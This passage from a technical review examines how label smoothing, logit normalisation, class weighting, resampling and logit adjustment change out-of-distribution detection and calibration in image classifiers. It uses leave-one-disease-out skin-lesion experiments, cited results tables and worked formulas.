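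With smoothing of 0.1, the ResNet-50 also accepted more sketches that it classified correctly, 1,370 instead of 1,074. Its confidence on sketches generally rose relative to photographs. That would be a fault in a detector meant to flag drawings, but partly a benefit in one meant to ignore changes of style.

### Does this apply to unseen classes?

The sketches showed known classes, and Xia and colleagues left other kinds of rejection, such as OOD detection, to future research. The extra push acts on training images, and a held-out class has none, so smoothing can change its logits only through features that it shares with the known classes. Smoothing therefore does not necessarily leave answers about a held-out class too confident, even though all of them are wrong. If the network's features for melanomas resemble those for badly learned moles, the melanomas' top logit may stay high. If they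 resemble those for typical moles, smoothing may lower the top logit for both.

There is also a way in which smoothing could help. In selective classification, a mole that the classifier mistakes for a keratosis should get low confidence. In OOD detection, the same mole is a known example and should pass. The AUROC for a fold combines two comparisons:

AUROC = a × A_right + (1 − a) × A_wrong,

where a is the accuracy on known examples, A_right is the AUROC of held-out examples against correctly classified known ones, and A_wrong is the AUROC against misclassified known ones. If smoothing makes the classifier relatively more confident when it misclassifies known images, it could raise A_wrong while lowering A_right. In an accurate classifier, A_right has most of the weight.

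*One Model, Many Behaviors* measured both quantities for 21 detectors and 56 versions of ResNet-50, each version trained on ImageNet with a different recipe. The table gives averages over the recipes for three of the detectors. GRAM compares feature statistics from several layers with those of the training data.

| Detector | Right against wrong known answers | Unseen against right known answers | Unseen against wrong known answers |
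|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

MSP is good at detecting the classifier's errors, so it often flags difficult known images as unseen. At 76% accuracy, its two detection results would combine to an AUROC of about 85%. GRAM's score is unrelated to whether the classifier is right, so Xia and colleagues' account gives little reason to expect smoothing to affect it the same way.

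The gap between the last two columns almost disappeared for networks trained with MixUp or CutMix, which blend pairs of images and their labels. These methods also soften the targets, so the result is consistent with soft targets raising confidence on misclassified known images relative to correctly classified ones. The overall AUROC still fell with both methods.

### Smoothing and the rest of the recipe

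Among the 56 recipes, a more accurate classifier was not always a better detector. Accuracy and AUROC tended to rise together up to the standard recipe's accuracy of 76.2%, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that, the correlation was −0.08, a very weak decline on average, but some of the most accurate recipes were much worse detectors than the others.

None of the comparisons changes smoothing alone. Some of the recipes still help to narrow down the cause:

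| Recipe | Accuracy | Mean AUROC over detectors | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.9% | 88.9% | 3.5% |
| AutoAugment (altered images) | 77.5% | 89.5% | 2.7% |
| AugMix (altered images) | 77.6% | 89.7% | 1.9% |
| MixUp (blended images and labels) | 77.6% | 84.1% | 20.4% |
| CutMix (pasted patches and blended labels) | 78.6% | 79.7% | 18.8% |
| TorchVision 2 (both of these, smoothing and more) | 80.9% | 74.3% | 41.3% |

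AutoAugment and AugMix change the training images but not their labels. They raised accuracy as much as MixUp did without harming detection, so higher accuracy can't explain MixUp's lower AUROC. Softer labels are a plausible cause, but the strange images MixUp produces could also be responsible.

CutMix alone accounts for much of the fall seen with TorchVision 2. The remaining five points could come from smoothing, but TorchVision 2 also includes MixUp, stronger image changes and weight averaging during training, so the table does not isolate the effect of smoothing.

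TorchVision 2's ECE of 41% also shows that softening can make a classifier very underconfident. The classifier is right 81% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 19 points of the ECE, and more than half must come from underconfidence. In a combined ECE, this underconfidence could hide overconfidence on a held-out class.

The training recipe changes the network's features as well as its confidence. Features became steadily more compressed from ordinary training to MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2, and the top logits of known and unseen images overlapped more. This hurt detectors that depend on the size of logits or activations. The choice of recipe alone explained 10% of the variance in AUROC and the detector 7%, but the interaction between them explained 21%. A detector that works best with ordinary training may therefore do poorly on a network trained with label smoothing,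 so experimenters should test the detector and recipe together.

Earlier research was more favourable to strong training recipes. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) found that classifiers that were more accurate on known classes also tended to be better at recognising unseen ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* argues that such studies compared different network designs and used only a few detectors, so larger or better networks may have produced part of the correlation. Better features from a stronger recipe could also offset some of the harm from smoothing, which matters for small medical datasets, where a classifier may be far from its best accuracy and have more to gain. But a correlation across whole recipes cannot show whether smoothing added to the gain or reduced it.

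Smoothing is also easy to overlook, because it is so common on ImageNet that researchers sometimes use it without reporting it. Xia and colleagues found it in the training recipes of many public ImageNet models that were accurate but surprisingly bad at detecting their own errors. Anyone reusing training code should check its value of α before comparing detectors.

### Correcting the score after training

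Xia and colleagues recommend logit normalisation for smoothed networks, following earlier research by Cattelan and Silva. It needs no retraining. One subtracts the average logit from every logit and replaces MSP with

maxₖ zₖ / (Σₖ |zₖ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where zₖ is the centred logit of class k and p is a setting chosen on validation data. A higher value means a more trustworthy prediction. Here are two sets of seven logits, with p = 2:

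| Centred logits | MSP | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.42 and six of −0.57 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 6.00, 3.80 and five of −1.96 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The two predictions have the same MSP, so they rank as equally reliable. The normalised score is lower for the second, which has the larger top logit. In a smoothed network, a large top logit for a given MSP is a sign of error, so normalising moves wrong answers down the ranking.

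Normalisation recovered most of the selective classification performance lost to label smoothing. It made little difference to networks trained without smoothing, where the size of the top logit adds little information about errors once MSP is known. Xia and colleagues chose p by how well the score separated correct from incorrect predictions on known classes. Choosing p this way would not leak information about a held-out class, but it might not find the best value for detecting one.

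### Normalising during training

LogitNorm is a different method with a similar name. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, noticed that once a network classifies an image correctly, it can keep lowering the ordinary loss just by making all its logits larger. This raises confidence without changing any answers. Their loss removes the incentive by dividing the logits by their overall size:

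loss = −log [exp(z_y / (τ‖z‖)) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ / (τ‖z‖))],

where y is the true class, ‖z‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared logits, and τ is a constant. The network can now reduce the loss only by changing the logits relative to one another.

Smoothing also stops the logits from growing without limit, but by lowering the target probability, whereas LogitNorm keeps the target at 1. With τ = 0.04, the value used for CIFAR-10, the network can still get extremely close to that target.

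Wei and colleagues compared LogitNorm with ordinary training but not with label smoothing. On six foreign datasets, LogitNorm reduced MSP's average FPR95 from 49.5% to 15.7% with CIFAR-10 as the known data, and from 79.8% to 58.5% with CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell by 54 points on one set of scenes but by less than one point on another.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, found that LogitNorm squeezes the features into a few directions and draws them towards zero. This loses information that other detectors need. Their extension, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the average distance to the classifier's decision boundaries instead:

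D = 1/(K − 1) × Σ_{i≠c} (z_c − zᵢ) / ‖w_c − wᵢ‖,

where c is the predicted class and wᵢ holds the last layer's weights for class i. Each term is the distance from the input's features to the boundary between class c and class i. The method has no τ to tune.

The table gives MSP's AUROC in per cent. Of the ImageNet tests, SSB-hard most resembles holding out classes.

| Known data | Unseen data | Ordinary training | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
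|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | SSB-hard | 72.1 | 67.5 | 70.5 |
| ImageNet | NINCO | 80.0 | 81.7 | 83.2 |
| ImageNet | Far-OOD average | 85.2 | 91.5 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD average | 80.3 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD average | 77.8 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD average | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD average | 90.7 | 96.7 | 96.7 |

Both methods helped a lot on the easier sets, but ordinary training was best on SSB-hard and on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100. The gains on foreign datasets are therefore weak evidence that either method would help detect a held-out disease.

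Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) also found that ordinary cross-entropy was the most consistent of the four training losses they compared in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*. The other three used distances or rankings, and the study did not test label smoothing. Each loss also had its own detection score, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

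Calibration figures for these methods depend on how the outputs are scaled. On CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues measured an ECE of 58.7% for LogitNorm from the raw logits and 4.1% after dividing the logits as in training. For ELogitNorm, the figures were 26.7% and 1.8%. An evaluator who applied softmax to the raw logits would wrongly conclude that both methods severely worsen calibration.

### Smoothing with classes of unequal size

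Label smoothing adds the same amount of probability to every class's target, however rare the class is. When melanoma is held out of ISIC 2019, dermatofibromas make up 1.1% of the known images. With α = 0.1, the average target for dermatofibroma across the training set is 0.9 × 0.0115 + 0.0143 = 0.025. This is more than twice the class's real share, and over half of it comes from images of other classes. The average target for moles falls from 0.62 to 0.57.

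Label smoothing shifts the classifier's output for unclear images slightly towards the rare classes, but it does not correct MSP's tendency to confuse tail and unseen images. In the earlier example with class frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, smoothing of 0.1 lowers the ideal MSP for the unseen image from 0.90 to 0.86 and leaves the tail image at 0.50, so the tail image still looks less familiar than the unseen one.

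Corrections based on class frequencies also have to account for smoothing. In the same example, Jiang and colleagues' method would need to subtract 0.86 and 0.14 from the predicted probabilities instead of 0.9 and 0.1. Class weights would change the values to subtract again.

Real networks may behave differently from this ideal. Classifiers make more mistakes on tail classes, so by Xia and colleagues' argument, smoothing should suppress the top logit less for tail classes than for head classes. That might reduce false alarms on tail examples, but it might also leave the classifier highly confident on unseen images that resemble badly learned tail examples. It is unclear from the argument which effect would be larger.

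Smoothing also made selective classification worse on Cityscapes, where the classes are unequal because roads fill far more of a street scene than traffic lights do. This is some evidence about class imbalance, but the results pool all the pixels, so the common classes dominate them, and they concern errors among known classes. Lee and Cheon used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have classes of equal size.

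An experimenter can measure the effect directly by training each fold at α = 0, 0.05 and 0.1 and keeping everything else the same, including the seeds. For eight diseases and five seeds, this takes 120 training runs instead of 40. The most informative results would be the AUROC against each known disease, which would show whether smoothing helps tail classes at the expense of head classes, and the separate values of A_right and A_wrong, which would show whether a change in AUROC comes from correctly classified images or misclassified ones.

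Choosing α for the final classifier by accuracy or ECE on known classes leaks no information about the test disease, but Lee and Cheon's results suggest that it can harm detection. Tuning α on a second held-out disease, as described earlier, avoids this harm without using the test disease, but each value of α requires another 28 classifiers per seed.

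## What does class weighting change?

In theory, giving rarer classes larger weights in the training loss shifts a classifier's probabilities towards them by a known amount. This shift changes which inputs look out-of-distribution, and it harms calibration unless one corrects for it. But the weights can lose much of their effect if the network trains long enough to fit its training data.

### The ideal weighted classifier

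Suppose an input belongs to class k with true probability pₖ, and examples of class k have weight wₖ. If the classifier gives class k the probability qₖ, its average loss on inputs like this one is

−Σₖ wₖ pₖ log qₖ.

Adding a little probability to class k reduces the loss at a rate of wₖpₖ/qₖ. At the minimum this rate must be the same for every class, because otherwise the classifier could do better by moving probability from one class to another. Since the probabilities add up to one,

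qₖ = wₖ pₖ / Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ.

In the earlier example, 90% of the training images belong to a head class and 10% to a tail class, so weights inversely proportional to class size are 1 for the head class and 9 for the tail class.

| True probabilities (head, tail) | MSP without weights | Weighted probabilities | MSP with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.92, 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |
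| 0.70, 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21, 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.90 |

Without class weights, the detector ranks an input with true class probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 as more anomalous than one with 0.9 and 0.1. Weighting reverses this order, so the detector flags the input with 0.9 and 0.1 first.

Class weighting can improve detection. In the earlier example, it lowers the unseen image's MSP from 0.9 to 0.5, the minimum for two classes, and raises the tail image's MSP from 0.5 to 0.9, so the detector accepts the tail image as known.

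But like the frequency-based correction of MSP, weighting can make an unseen class harder to detect if it resembles a rare known one. If the unseen class's images had the true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 in the table, weighting would raise their MSP from 0.70 to 0.79.

The formula covers only scores based on probabilities. It does not determine the energy score, because adding a constant to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities. Weighting can affect distance scores only by changing the features.

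### Calibration, and how to restore it

When the true probabilities of the head and tail classes are 0.7 and 0.3 and their weights are 1 and 9, the ideal weighted classifier predicts the tail class with 79% confidence but is right 30% of the time. Dividing each output by its class's weight and rescaling the results to add up to one recovers the true probabilities. Here 0.206/1 = 0.206 and 0.794/9 = 0.088, which rescale to 0.7 and 0.3.

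Caplin, Martin and Marx tested this correction in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022), using 112,120 chest X-rays, of which fewer than 2% were labelled as showing pneumonia. They trained networks with three relative weights for pneumonia: 0.5 (the same as for other images), 0.9 and 0.99. Only the equally weighted networks were calibrated, and the calibration error grew with the weight. At a weight of 0.99, the predicted odds of pneumonia should be 99 times too high, so an output of 50% should mean a 1% chance. The measured errors closely followed the formula at each weight, and dividing out the weights restored calibration.

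Caplin and colleagues averaged the outputs of 80 networks for each image, which usually reduces overconfidence. The correction may work less well for a single network, because it removes only the error that the class weights caused.

If a network behaves like the ideal classifier, an experimenter can compute both versions of maximum softmax probability (MSP) from one training run, one before dividing out the class weights and one after. Choosing between them, like choosing any other setting, requires a second held-out class.

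### Weights that fade during training

In this formula, the weights change the output only for training examples the network is uncertain about. If the network becomes certain that a training image is a mole, pₖ is 1 for moles and 0 for every other class, so the weighted output for moles is also 1 whatever the weights are. Large networks often fit every training label, so the weights may have little lasting effect.

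Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested class weighting on a network that distinguished cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. They trained it for 1,000 epochs with 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. By the end, there was no clear relation between the weights and that number.

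They also showed the networks images from CIFAR-10's other eight classes, which the networks had not seen in training. On average, 74% of the differently weighted models agreed on whether such an image was a cat or a dog. Networks with the same class weights but different seeds agreed 71% of the time. The first figure is slightly inflated because each model's answer was a majority vote over nine seeds, but the comparison gives no sign that class weights changed how the networks classified unseen images.

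Earlier theory about linear models explains this. Once a model separates its training examples, its logits can keep growing. The examples nearest the boundary then dominate the loss, and the boundary settles as far from them as possible. That position depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed a more rigorous theory of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), their analysis also suggests that weights can still influence how well a model generalises if training stops after a limited number of steps. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the cat and dog test and again found that the effect of weighting had vanished after many epochs.

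Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, preserved some of the effect of class weighting, presumably because it stops the logits from growing without limit. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, also preserved some of it in a residual network, for reasons they could not establish. Dropout did not preserve the effect. The effect also depends on the number of epochs. A language model usually fine-tuned for three or four epochs needed more than 100 before the effect of the strongest weights stabilised.

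This helps explain why the X-ray networks followed the formula so closely. Caplin and colleagues used batch normalisation and stopped training early, and pneumonia is hard to recognise on an X-ray, so the networks probably still gave uncertain predictions for many images. A skin classifier trained the same way should also respond to its weights. But if one fold stops after 10 epochs and another after 80, the same weighting rule may have a much stronger effect in the first.

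An experimenter can check whether the weights are still active by dividing them out and measuring calibration on validation images from the known classes. Calibration should improve if the weights are still active and worsen if their effect has faded.

### Resampling

One can change how often a rare class's examples appear in training instead of weighting the class. Oversampling repeats examples of the rare class, and undersampling discards examples of the common one. Showing an image nine times per epoch adds as much to the total loss as showing it once with a weight of nine, so the ideal classifier is the same.

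Most research on how such corrections affect calibration tests resampling rather than weights, and uses clinical models that estimate a patient's risk of some outcome. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) found that resampling made logistic regression strongly overestimate the risk of the rarer outcome. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to six algorithms and 18 kinds of simulated data, with 2,000 datasets of each kind. In every scenario, uncorrected models were calibrated at least as well as corrected ones.

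*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested resampling on data from 605,842 patients in ten datasets. The study made the two outcomes equally common in training by undersampling, oversampling, or using SMOTE, which creates artificial examples between real ones. The median change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.01, so resampling barely affected how well the models ranked patients. The Brier score typically rose by 0.029 to 0.080, meaning the predicted probabilities became less accurate.

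With two classes, balancing the data should raise the log odds of the rare outcome by the logarithm of the class ratio. The calibration intercept measures the resulting error. It is 0 when the overall level of risk is right and negative when the model overestimates risk. The table compares the intercept expected from this formula with the ones Andersen and colleagues measured in five of their tests. XGBoost and gradient boosting combine many small decision trees, and AutoGluon combines several kinds of model.

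| Outcome and model | Share of cases | Predicted intercept | No resampling | Oversampling | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.08 | −2.12 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.71 | −1.83 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.27 | −3.42 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, AutoGluon | 4.0% | −3.18 | 0.20 | −1.36 | −3.51 |
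| Death in intensive care, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −0.91 | −3.16 |

Undersampling produced roughly the predicted error in all five tests. Oversampling did so in the first three but had much less effect in the last two. The models in those two tests also made predictions that were too extreme after oversampling, a sign of overfitting. They had probably fitted the rare cases so closely that extra copies added little, much as class weights lose their effect in a neural network. In a separate test, on low blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, even undersampling caused less than half the predicted error.

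Byrd and Lipton found a similar difference in neural networks. When they removed many of the cat or dog images from the training set, the network assigned more images to the larger class, including images of unseen classes and random noise. This is the head-class error described earlier, and weighting the loss to compensate for the imbalance did not correct it.

Undersampling therefore seems to be the more dependable way to change a large network's behaviour, but it can discard most of the training data. With melanoma held out, balancing ISIC 2019 would leave at most 1,673 of 20,809 images, which could weaken the learned features and harm detection.

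The same correction should repair calibration after resampling. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* tested a formula of this kind on logistic regression and tree-based models, and the corrected predictions were generally better calibrated than the uncorrected ones. But some models remained miscalibrated even after Carriero and colleagues shifted each model's log odds by the best-fitting constant. Resampling must have changed more in those models than the apparent class frequencies.

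Researchers who propose resampling methods rarely check for this damage. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 empirical studies of such methods and found that none had measured calibration.

The small changes in AUROC for clinical outcomes aren't evidence about OOD detection. Shifting every patient's log odds by the same amount doesn't change their order, so this AUROC should stay the same. But MSP is the larger of the two class probabilities, so the same shift can reverse the order of two inputs, as in the first table.

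### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment adds a term based on class frequency to the logits instead of multiplying the loss. Anudeep and Sundaresan use the version

loss = log [1 + Σ_{c≠y} exp(z_c − z_y + τ log(π_c/π_y))],

where y is the true class, z_c is the logit of class c, π_c is its share of the training data, and τ sets the strength. With τ = 0 this is the ordinary loss. With τ = 1 and class shares of 90% and 10%, a tail example's logit must exceed the head class's by an extra log 9, or 2.2, to reach the same loss as before. A head example needs 2.2 less.

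After an ordinary softmax on z, the ideal output is proportional to pₖ/πₖ^τ. At τ = 1 this matches the result with inverse-frequency weights, so true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 again become 0.5 and 0.5. At τ = 2 they become 0.1 and 0.9, which favours the tail class. Anudeep and Sundaresan train one classifier at each of τ = 0, 1 and 2 and average their probabilities.

Logit adjustment differs from weighting when the network can separate its training data. Weighting only increases the loss from errors, so it has little effect on a network that makes none on its training data. Logit adjustment increases the gap between logits needed for a low loss, even on examples that the network already classifies correctly. Very long training might weaken this effect too, since a fixed gap of 2.2 matters less as the logits grow. One can also apply the adjustment after training, by subtracting τ log πₖ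 from each logit. Training then cannot weaken it, although the adjustment will hardly change an extremely confident prediction.

Combining these corrections requires recalculating them. Weighting by inverse frequency and then subtracting τ log πₖ with τ = 1 would correct for class size twice. So would subtracting class frequencies from MSP, the correction described earlier, after weighting, because an ideal weighted classifier already gives an uninformative input equal probabilities.

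### Does weighting improve detection of unseen classes?

A direct test would train the same classifier with and without class weights and compare the AUROC on held-out classes. The evidence discussed here is less direct. Byrd and Lipton varied the weights and tested on unseen classes, but they recorded which class the network chose, not how confident it was. Two networks can choose the same class with very different confidence, so their results do not rule out an effect on MSP.

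Weighted loss is common in medical OOD research. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (2021) used it to train a classifier on ISIC 2019 with dermatofibroma and vascular lesions held out. *Out of distribution detection for skin and malaria images* (2021) also used it, and added rotated copies of a rare class of malaria images. Readers cannot tell from a weighted classifier's AUROC alone whether the weights helped. If a study also adds copies, the weights should be based on the class sizes after copying.

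Methods designed for unbalanced data often include logit adjustment. Liu and colleagues trained their classifiers with it, and COCL, the outlier-class method described earlier, applies it after training. Anudeep and Sundaresan credit logit adjustment for COCL's good balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on each known class. Set beside the detection results given earlier, the accuracies show how little this can help with unseen classes:

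| Medical dataset | Balanced accuracy, outlier exposure | Balanced accuracy, COCL | AUROC on held-out classes, outlier exposure | AUROC on held-out classes, COCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 19.7% | 43.9% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| ISIC 2019 | 43.7% | 66.2% | 44.8% | 49.2% |
| Tissue slides | 40.4% | 81.7% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

COCL classified the known classes far more evenly, but its AUROC stayed close to chance. The two methods differ in several other ways, so logit adjustment may have helped or harmed detection here. But a correction that improves tail-class accuracy won't necessarily improve detection. Similarly, Feng and colleagues report that simple combinations of OOD detectors with methods for unbalanced classification worked poorly in the paper that introduced PASCL.

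Measuring the effect of class weighting in a leave-one-class-out test with eight diseases and five seeds would take 80 training runs, 40 with weights and 40 without. Computing the AUROC separately against each known disease would show whether weighting makes tail examples look more familiar and head examples less familiar. Both changes could be large and still cancel out in the overall AUROC. The experimenter should train both versions for the same number of epochs, then repeat some folds with more epochs in case the effect of the weights fades with longer training.

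### Combining weights with label smoothing

PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss* accepts both class weights and a label-smoothing strength. Their combined effect depends on which part of the loss the weights multiply.

In the earlier example of two classes with weights of 1 and 9, smoothing of 0.1 gives each example a target of 0.95 for its own class and 0.05 for the other. If the code multiplies the whole smoothed loss by the weight of the example's true class, the weight does not change the best output for that example. An unmistakable example of either class should therefore get an MSP of 0.95.

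If the code instead multiplies each class's term in the smoothed loss by that class's own weight, the ideal output is proportional to the weight times the target:

- For a head example, 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 and 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, so the MSP is 0.95/1.40 = 0.68.
- For a tail example, 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, so the MSP is 8.55/8.60 = 0.99.

Every typical head example now looks less familiar than a typical tail example, even though neither is ambiguous to the network. The gap widens with more classes and greater imbalance. When melanoma is held out of ISIC 2019 and the weights are inversely proportional to class size, an unmistakable mole has an ideal MSP of only 0.30, compared with 0.97 for a dermatofibroma. Moles make up 62% of the known images in that fold, so MSP could become nearly useless.

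Longer training would not remove this distortion, because the best output here depends on the weights and training brings the network closer to it. The effect of the weights does fade with training when the best output for a training example is a probability of 1, whatever its weight.

A one-line test shows which version a piece of code uses. It computes the loss for a single head example with both logits equal to zero, using the weights and smoothing above. The result should be 0.69 if the weight multiplies the example's whole loss and 0.97 if each class's term has its own weight.

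### New weights for every fold

Each fold needs weights calculated from the classes that remain. A common formula is

wₖ = N / (K nₖ),

where N is the number of training images, K the number of known classes and nₖ the size of class k. This makes the average weight per image exactly 1.

Reusing weights computed from all eight diseases in ISIC 2019 would change the average weight per training image to 1.78 with moles held out and 0.88 with dermatofibroma held out. The ratios between the remaining classes would still be right, so the ideal probabilities would not change. But the loss would be about twice as large in the first fold as in the second, which changes the size of the training steps with some optimisers and weakens any L2 regularisation relative to the loss. Some code avoids this by dividing the loss by the total weight.

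Other weighting rules also change the ratios between class weights. For example, a rule might set each class's weight to the size of the largest class divided by its own size, up to a maximum of 20. With all eight diseases, dermatofibroma reaches the maximum and gets 7 times the weight of melanoma. Without moles, melanoma is the largest class, and dermatofibroma should get 19 times its weight. Reusing the old weights would give dermatofibroma much less influence than recalculating them.

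Removing a class usually means renumbering the classes after it. If the list of weights isn't updated to match, each of those classes could get the weight of the class before it. The code might still run without an error, and the only symptom would be strange results in that fold.

Even when the weights are recalculated for each fold, the largest is 54 times the smallest with melanoma held out but only 19 times with moles held out, so weighting may change the AUROC more in the melanoma fold. If tuning holds out a second disease, each pair of held-out diseases needs its own weights. The experimenter should save the class weights used in training with each fold's scores, because the calibration correction divides by them.
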